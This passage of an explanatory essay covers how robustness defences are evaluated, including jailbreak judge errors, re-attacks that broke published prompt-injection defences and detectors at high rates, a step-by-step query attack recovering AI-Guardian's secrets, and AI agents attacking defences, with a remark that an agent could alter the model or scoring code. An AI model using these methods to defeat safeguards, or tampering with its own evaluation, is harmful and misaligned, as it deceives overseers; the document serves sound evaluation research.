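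For A this gives (0.27 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 10%. The example is realistic. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges produce more false positives on models with Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to turn unsafe replies into meaningless text. They also compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found that the success rates from the two judges differed by up to 24% depending on the model and up to 25% depending on the attack.

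### Auditing the judge

An audit needs people to label a sample of replies from each defence and each attack without knowing which defence produced them or what the judge decided. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 by hand, which is enough to reveal a badly failing judge but not always to correct a score. With 100 harmless replies from defence A, the estimated false-positive rate of 20% would be uncertain by eight points. If the estimate were 12%, the corrected success rate for A would be 19%, almost the same as for B.

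The estimate of how many harmful replies a judge misses also depends on how the auditor picks the sample. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 replies. The auditor labels all 100, plus 100 of the 900 unflagged replies, and finds 80 harmful replies in the first group and 5 in the second. Those 5 represent about 45 harmful replies among all 900, so the judge missed about 45 of 125, or 36%. The raw counts would give a miss rate of only 5 of 85, or 6%.

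*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) may understate how many harmful replies its judges missed. It pooled 600 human labels and found that the judges flagged 2.3% of harmless replies and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. For two of the models, however, the sample was balanced between flagged and unflagged replies. If unflagged replies were more common in the full test and the calculation did not correct for this, the judges missed more than 23.6% of harmful replies.

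A simpler correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful replies the judge missed, so it gives 9% for defence A and 18% for B. It also fails if the precision was measured on a different set of replies. The HarmBench classifier's precision of 0.835 was measured on replies of which 45% were harmful. With the same error rates, a defence with a true attack success rate of 3% would score about 18%, and multiplying by 0.835 would lower that only to 15%. Gao therefore recommends measuring precision and recall on the same data as the reported result.

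*SARSteer* (2025) proposes a defence for models that take audio input and, unusually, publishes its judge's errors in full. Of 500 replies, the judge wrongly flagged 43 and missed 3. *SARSteer* concludes that the judge overstates the risk and so, if anything, understates the defence's benefit. This second conclusion holds if the judge makes errors at the same rate with and without the defence. If the defence replaces ambiguous answers with plain refusals, false positives will fall along with successful attacks, and the benefit will look too large. Separate error tables for defended and undefended replies would show whether the error rates differ.

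Using several judges helps less than expected because they can make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels and found that four judges did only slightly better than chance. On some kinds of request, the judges almost all agreed and were wrong. The sample was harder than ordinary test data because it contained only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. The result therefore doesn't show that judges are near chance on ordinary data. The paper also says that 78% of the labelled replies were harmful, but by its own counts (1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless), 78% were harmless.

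Papers should state the judge's exact version, its full instructions and how much of each reply it reads. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation varies substantially with the wording of its instructions. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that changes in formatting harm reliability more than changes in meaning. JudgeZoo warns users when their settings differ from those in the paper that introduced a judge. Authors should also save the replies so that they can be scored again if a company updates or withdraws a hosted judge.

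The requests used to test a defence also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found some that broke no reasonable rule, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The evaluation counts each answer to these requests as a successful attack, even though answering them doesn't make a model unsafe.

### Attempts and computing budgets

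Without an ε, the natural way to limit an attacker is by effort. *AdversariaLLM* records the number of queries, the running time and the amount of computation, and it separates the effort of finding an input from that of sampling replies to it. GCG puts nearly all its effort into the search, while other attacks search very little and sample thousands of replies. A comparison of two defences should allow the attacker the same effort against both, and enough that doubling it changes the results little.

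The number of replies per request can affect the reported success rate more than the attack does. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for GCG. The first figure came from the best of 392 replies to each request and the second from a single reply. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. When they drew 50 replies to each of the 160 unaltered requests, Llama 2 7B "failed" on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88%, with a different judge. Some of the 83% must reflect the requests that were not harmful, but the result shows that an attack may add little to plain repetition.

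Sampling more replies per request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear broken on 39% of requests after 50 replies each. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that draws many replies had the highest success rate before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. As with randomised image defences, the number of attempts should match what a real attacker could make. Someone should then read at least one flagged reply for every request counted as broken.

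### Refusing harmless requests

Every defence needs a test on harmless requests, preferably ones that sound dangerous. XSTest has 250 of these, including one that asks how to stab a balloon to make it pop, and OR-Bench-Hard has 1,000. Beyer and colleagues found that many papers report only general ability tests, which can miss a model that has become too cautious. Refusal tests take little compute because each request needs one reply and no attack. At a refusal rate of 10%, the margin of error is about four percentage points on XSTest and two on OR-Bench-Hard. Some of the larger collections contain requests that a developer might reasonably want the model to refuse, so reading a sample of the refusals is worthwhile.

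The tests for attack success and for refusals of harmless requests must use the same model, template and system message. Otherwise a paper could report low attack success under a strict system message and few refusals under a relaxed one, even though no single version of the model achieves both. Many defences have an adjustable threshold, and the fairest way to compare them is to set each one to refuse the same share of harmless requests before attacking it.

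### Published defences tested again

The largest re-evaluation so far is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, typically against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search with little computation. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks with a lot of computation, choosing from gradient methods, reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model proposes changes. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. They followed each defence's original test where they could and checked every success by hand in case the attack had only fooled the scoring.

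| Defence | Approach | New attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's own request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model against known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% |
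| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The attack on Data Sentinel, the last of the twelve defences, made the model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Where results can be compared directly, the gaps are very large. A benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported a rate of 2%.

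The scores cannot be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. The gaps also reflect both better attacks and more attempts, since a search tries many inputs for each task. Allowing many attempts is fair if a real attacker can keep trying, but the gaps do not necessarily mean that the original figures were miscalculated. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tested several published defences with a search aimed at whatever quantity each one computes, and describes the results as the outcome of a harder test, "not a correction of the original papers".

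On a subset of the defences, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in every case. The comparison isn't at equal effort, because hundreds of people had far more attempts and ideas than one program. Still, a defence can withstand a well-built automated attack and fail against a human attacker, and Nasr and colleagues advise authors to try breaking their own defence by hand before they publish.

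## Release, peer review and independent re-testing

Independent researchers found most of the faulty evaluations described so far, and how quickly they did so depended largely on what the original authors had released. Carlini and colleagues note in their 2019 guide that Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding one conference's defences than attacking them.

### What a release should contain

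The guide treats source code as the definitive reference for a defence, because an eight-page conference paper rarely has room for every detail. Code alone still leaves much of a claim untestable, so a release should also include the other items in this table:

| Item | What an outsider can test with it |
|---|---|
| A fixed, numbered version of the code | Whether the defence and attack match the paper, and what later versions changed |
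| The trained weights behind the published table | Whether this model gives the published figures, and how it holds up under a better attack |
| A settings file for each result, with random seeds | Whether the budget, loss and number of steps are those in the paper |
| A one-line script that classifies an input with the full defence | Whether a given image fools the defence, without relying on the evaluation code |
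| The attacked images, unrounded | Whether the attack stayed within its budget, and whether the score is correct |
| The result for each image under each attack | How many images survive all the attacks together |
| The software environment, with exact library versions | Whether a different result comes from the defence or from a changed library |

The files of attacked images and per-image results are small. The attacked versions of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take up about 120 MB per attack, and a text file with one character per image can record which ones the model still classified correctly. The per-image results also save outsiders computing time. If the paper's attack has already fooled the model on 700 of 1,000 images, someone with a better attack needs to run it only on the other 300.

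The released code and weights have to match. Sabre's developers eventually released a trained CIFAR-10 model, but Carlini found that with the fourth version of the code, its accuracy under the supplied PGD attack was 100%, while the paper reports 93%. The MNIST model's accuracy on ordinary images fell to 10%. He concludes that this version can't be the code behind the original experiments. Retrained weights could also explain the CIFAR-10 mismatch. A checksum of the original weights, published with the paper, would have shown whether the released weights were the same.

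Sometimes a released model contradicts its paper, and checkers can find this without running an attack. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes an audit of papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% of the released model's parameters had been trained.

Attackers should release their adversarial images too. Carlini sent Diallo and Patras a list of adversarial examples for Sabre's fourth version, but by his account they were unwilling to check them despite several requests. The check would have taken minutes with a working one-line script.

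Failed attacks are also worth publishing. The website *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* lists attempts by several AI models to break a collection of defences, with a log and the resulting accuracy for each attempt, whether or not it succeeded. Developers who say their adaptive attacks failed could publish the same information so readers can judge the quality of the attacks.

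### Artifact evaluation

Many security conferences have a committee that examines a paper's "artifacts", meaning its code, data and models. The rules differ a lot between conferences.

USENIX Security has the strictest rules of the conferences considered here. Its open-science policy began with the 2025 conference, according to its *Artifact Evaluation* page. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, the conference rejects papers whose authors don't share their artifacts, even after conditional acceptance. It allows exceptions for reasons such as licensing, but expects authors to release whatever they can. For 2026, it also required authors to make artifacts available during review or explain why they could not, so reviewers could in principle run a defence before deciding on the paper. In its *Submission instructions*, secartifacts asks for a permanent link to an archive such as Zenodo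 and rules out GitHub, where authors can change the files later. USENIX's preliminary call for 2027 still provides for an open-science appendix.

IEEE S&P, which accepted both AI-Guardian and Sabre, is less strict. For its 2027 conference, it "strongly encouraged" authors to share the artifacts of accepted papers. Its *Artifact Evaluation Process* for 2026 began after acceptance, so it could not affect which papers were accepted. Authors chose which badges to apply for, and evaluators worked from the authors' own instructions.

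According to USENIX Security's *Badges* page, the "Artifacts Available" badge means that the committee could retrieve from a permanent public archive everything the authors had promised. A defence paper that never promised its trained weights could therefore earn the badge without them. Two other badges are optional, one for artifacts that function and one for results that the committee reproduced. Results published by secartifacts include papers with one, two and three badges, and a missing badge may mean only that the authors did not apply for it.

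None of the badges certifies that an attack was strong enough. If a sign error in the attack code leaves a model with 93% accuracy when the authors run it, the committee will get 93% too and count the result as reproduced.

Committee members have enough time to look beyond reproduction. The *Call for AEC Members* from NDSS, another leading security conference, estimates 10 to 15 hours per review and asks each member for five reviews a year. Carlini says breaking a published defence typically takes a few hours. Most volunteers lack his experience, and NDSS welcomes junior students, but volunteers could still double the number of attack steps, reverse the step direction or re-score the saved images. Doing this for every defence paper would catch some of the errors that reproduction misses.

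In *position paper living artifacts enabling vertical progress in cybersecurity research*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) judge that artifact evaluation has improved the availability and quality of artifacts but has not yet led other researchers to reuse them more.

### How many releases support their papers

Machine-learning conferences rely more on self-reporting by authors. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues say in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* that hardly anyone verifies the reproducibility checklists that authors fill in at major venues. They built AuditOwl, an AI system that compares a paper's claims with its code, and ran it on 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025. Only 87 had retrievable code. AuditOwl could find the code that produced every result it traced for just eight papers.

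AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in those 87 papers, mostly missing code and differences between the described method and the implemented one. It rated 388 of them high or medium severity. Eleven researchers checked 120 findings and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. AuditOwl therefore raises few false alarms, but this check doesn't measure how many bugs it misses.

The ICML audit that 程 describes also reran experiments. A company used AI agents on all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation in 2026, of which 92 made at least five checkable claims. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims for 34 of these papers, and more than 80% for only eight. Four papers relied on AI models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

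程 describes the remaining 58 papers as no longer reproducible, which is too strong. The agents may have reproduced up to 40% of the claims in each, and some failures may have been the agents' fault. The article does distinguish failed reproduction from fraud. Both studies cover machine learning in general and measure whether a release supports its paper. The proportion of releases that contain a correct robustness evaluation could be even lower.

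### What the reviewers missed

In his 2023 paper on AI-Guardian, Carlini suggested that IEEE S&P in particular should develop better ways of catching papers with as many oversights as AI-Guardian's. The conference accepted Sabre for its 2024 meeting.

The impossible figures in both papers were the easiest faults to spot, but AI-Guardian's reviewers also missed a gap in its security argument. The defence depends entirely on keeping some information secret, and the 2019 guide requires that attackers be unable to extract such a secret by querying the model. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether attackers could do so. They also never defined the set of possible secrets, and advised users to "try different patterns".

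Carlini blames either reviewers' lack of expertise or their overwork. He compares a strong robustness claim to a claimed solution of P = NP, a famous open problem in computer science. A reviewer from another field would know to ask an expert about a P = NP claim, but reviewers of defence papers often don't realise how many earlier robustness claims have failed. He also thinks reviewers are more attracted to a claim of near-perfect robustness than to a small improvement. He acknowledges that reviewers are volunteers who may receive a stack of papers just after finishing their own submissions. Colleagues he respects, he says, advised him not to publish the criticism.

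His diagnosis is partly a guess, since we can't tell from the decisions alone whether the reviewers lacked knowledge or time. Either way, a conference could ask one person to compare the accuracy figures in every defence paper, which takes minutes per paper, instead of hoping that each set of reviewers includes a specialist.

Re-testing after publication is an unreliable safeguard because it brings little academic credit. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues observe that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. A bad evaluation may therefore go unchallenged until someone has found enough others to justify a paper. To encourage faster work, Carlini has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks a new defence from a top security conference before he does.

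*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that the situation is worse for language models because the problems are harder and less clearly defined.

### What to do when someone finds a bug

The two IEEE S&P cases went differently. AI-Guardian's developers released their source code, discussed the defence with Carlini and acknowledged that his attack worked. The Sabre exchange led to four versions of the code and an appeal to the conference chairs. However, Carlini gave Diallo and Patras an advance copy of his criticism, printed their reply in full and limited his own response to two points.

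These cases suggest a reasonable procedure:

1. The attacker privately sends the authors the attacked version number, the changed code and the adversarial images, with a date for publication.
2. The authors run those images through the full defence before debating anything else.
3. If they correct the code, they keep the old version online and publish the new one under its own number, with a list of every change.
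4. They rerun the paper's experiments on the new version and report whether the original figures come back.

A few weeks' notice is usually enough, and Carlini was generous to wait six weeks for Sabre's missing fix. Notice also protects the attacker, who may have made the mistake. If the developers of Ensemble Everything Everywhere had seen Zhang and colleagues' attack on it early, they might have caught the bug that let the attack exceed its budget.

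Rerunning the experiments helps distinguish a correction from a new defence. If authors left out a component by accident, restoring it should reproduce the published figures. If it doesn't, either the original results were wrong or the defence has changed. A changed defence needs its own description and evaluation, and can't rely on the old paper's claim. Carlini believes that research code should reflect the experiments performed, and that authors shouldn't make major changes to it afterwards. Numbered versions address that concern and still allow bug fixes.

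The original claim needs a correction even while the authors are preparing a fix. Otherwise they can keep releasing new versions for others to break while the published robustness figure stays in the proceedings without a warning.

### AI tools that read papers and code

In 2024, Carlini used GPT-4 to criticise Sabre's figures. He gave it the 2019 checklist and a screenshot from the paper, asked for one sign of a flawed evaluation, and told it which paragraph or figure to focus on. GPT-4 identified the impossible accuracy at ε = 0.5 and the higher accuracy on speech under attack.

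Diallo and Patras objected that generative models should not judge research papers, because the models often get facts wrong and their inputs bias their answers. The second point is fair, since Carlini told GPT-4 where to look and implied in his prompt that something was wrong. He did not report trying the same prompt on a sound paper, so the exercise doesn't show that GPT-4 could have reviewed Sabre unaided.

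GPT-4 estimated the 92.66% in Carlini's paper from the chart and may have misread it, although Carlini says he checked its answers. But a misreading wouldn't make Sabre's results valid, because anyone can check the chart and the argument without an AI model.

Later systems are much better at finding errors, though the evidence comes from other fields. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI checkers on policy evaluation papers in economics. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one found 99%, on a test set with a single error per paper. It is unknown whether the same models would find a misplaced gradient wrapper in attack code as reliably.

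Tools that only read a paper seem less dependable. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) reports on a December 2026 study of 1,404 machine-learning submissions, in which eight AI reviewers together did not mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. The study gave the AI reviewers no credit for any real weaknesses they may have found that the humans missed. AI tools for vetting research are also easy to deceive, according to Ananya's *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026).

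Running the code seems to help reviewers. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) had AI agents write and review 936 studies, and concludes that they checked work reliably when they ran the code. The agents also kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Robustness papers could do the same on a much smaller scale by linking each number in a table to the saved results for each image.

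### GPT-4 and the attack on AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian has three secrets: a mask M that selects pixels to overwrite, a pattern Z to put there, and a permutation P that shuffles the class labels. It classifies an image x as

$$g(x)=P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big),\qquad t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z$$

The attacker knows the base model f and can query the defended model g for its class scores. Carlini recovered the secrets one at a time:

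1. To find the mask, he changed one pixel at a time. If the scores stayed exactly the same, the defence was overwriting that pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this took 785 queries.
2. To find the permutation, he ran a short PGD attack on f from every class towards every other. Training had taught f to answer P(y) when an image of class y contains the pattern, so P(y) was the easiest class to reach.
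3. To find the pattern, he adjusted a guess until his own copy of the defence gave the same scores as the real one. This could reuse the earlier queries.

Each step of the attack worked on all 100 models Carlini trained to test it. On the developers' own models, with a budget of 0.25, the complete attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. Carlini also describes this as cutting robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% is apparently the share of images on which the models gave some other wrong answer.

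GPT-4 wrote the attack code from Carlini's instructions, although he fixed some simple bugs by hand. The ideas were his, and GPT-4 implemented them faithfully, including several that failed. It wrote routine code well but made mistakes in the complicated parts, and it never replied to an unclear instruction with a question. Carlini thought he could have written the code faster himself. That was in 2023, and the division of labour has since changed.

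### AutoAdvExBench

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break a defence from start to finish. An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the defence. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its clean accuracy. In the March 2025 version, Carlini and colleagues used 51 implementations from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, where the same kinds of defence appear in clean, simple code. They added newer models for the ICML version that July.

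| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 real-code implementations, and in 29 of those failures it never produced a differentiable version of the defence. It produced a working function from image to class scores for 31 implementations, a differentiable version for 22, a successful FGSM attack for 13 and a successful PGD attack for 11. None of the models tested in March broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because they kept calling functions that this old library doesn't have. Giving an agent the paper as well as the code did not help, and sometimes made it do worse.

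These scores are out of date. No score for a 2026 model seems to have been published, but current agents would probably do far better. In *Claudini*, presented at ICML 2026, coding agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed existing methods.

### Auto-ART's warning for masked gradients

*Auto-ART*, by the independent researcher Abhijit Talluri, includes a program that looks for masked gradients before it runs any expensive attacks. Its main signal, called FOSC, is the average size of the gradient over n images:

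$$\mathrm{FOSC}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y_i)\big\|_2$$

A FOSC value above 0.1 triggers a warning. The full test combines FOSC with two other signals: the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. It flags a model when at least two of the three are high. Talluri reports that the full test detected gradient masking in 92% of 12 set-ups known to have it.

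By this formula, a gradient of exactly zero gives a FOSC of zero, so the main signal misses the simplest kind of masking. The sensitivity signal would probably miss it too, because a zero gradient usually stays at zero when a little noise is added. The remaining signal can't trigger the warning alone, so Sabre's third version, where PGD never moved, could pass. Talluri acknowledges that FOSC is less informative for non-differentiable components.

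The 92% is also weak evidence because Talluri chose the threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 set-ups. Among ten public CIFAR-10 models, FOSC flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy. Talluri sees this as a sign of unreliable gradients, but a less robust model may simply have larger gradients. The timings for AutoAttack are also inconsistent, at about 360 seconds per model in the text and between 1,080 and 5,420 seconds in a table.

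### What an automated attack proves

An AI agent's successful attack is easy to verify because an auditor can check that the images stay within the attack budget and re-score them with a fresh copy of the defence. This check works even if the agent's code is unreadable and its explanation is wrong. The auditor needs a fresh copy because the agent could have changed the model or the scoring code, deliberately or by accident. Even then, Carlini and colleagues caution that a success on their benchmark is not a definitive break of the published defence, because their implementation may be simplified or use poor settings.

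An agent's failure is much harder to interpret. Suppose 90% of new defences are weak, and an agent breaks 40% of the weak ones and none of the strong ones. If it fails on a particular defence, the chance that the defence is weak is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.6}{0.9\times0.6+0.1}\approx 84\%$$

The failed attack lowers the chance that the defence is weak only from 90% to 84%. If the agent could break 95% of weak defences, a failed attack would lower that chance to 31%, so failures become more informative as agents improve. But the calculation requires the agent's success rate on defences of the same kind, and a rate measured on tidy exercises would be misleading.

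The log of a failed attack can show whether the agent made a serious attempt. In one *AutoAdvExBench* run, an agent attacked a non-differentiable defence by writing a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the image's pixels. The attack ran without an error but failed, and the accuracy remaining after the attack was not evidence that the defence was robust.
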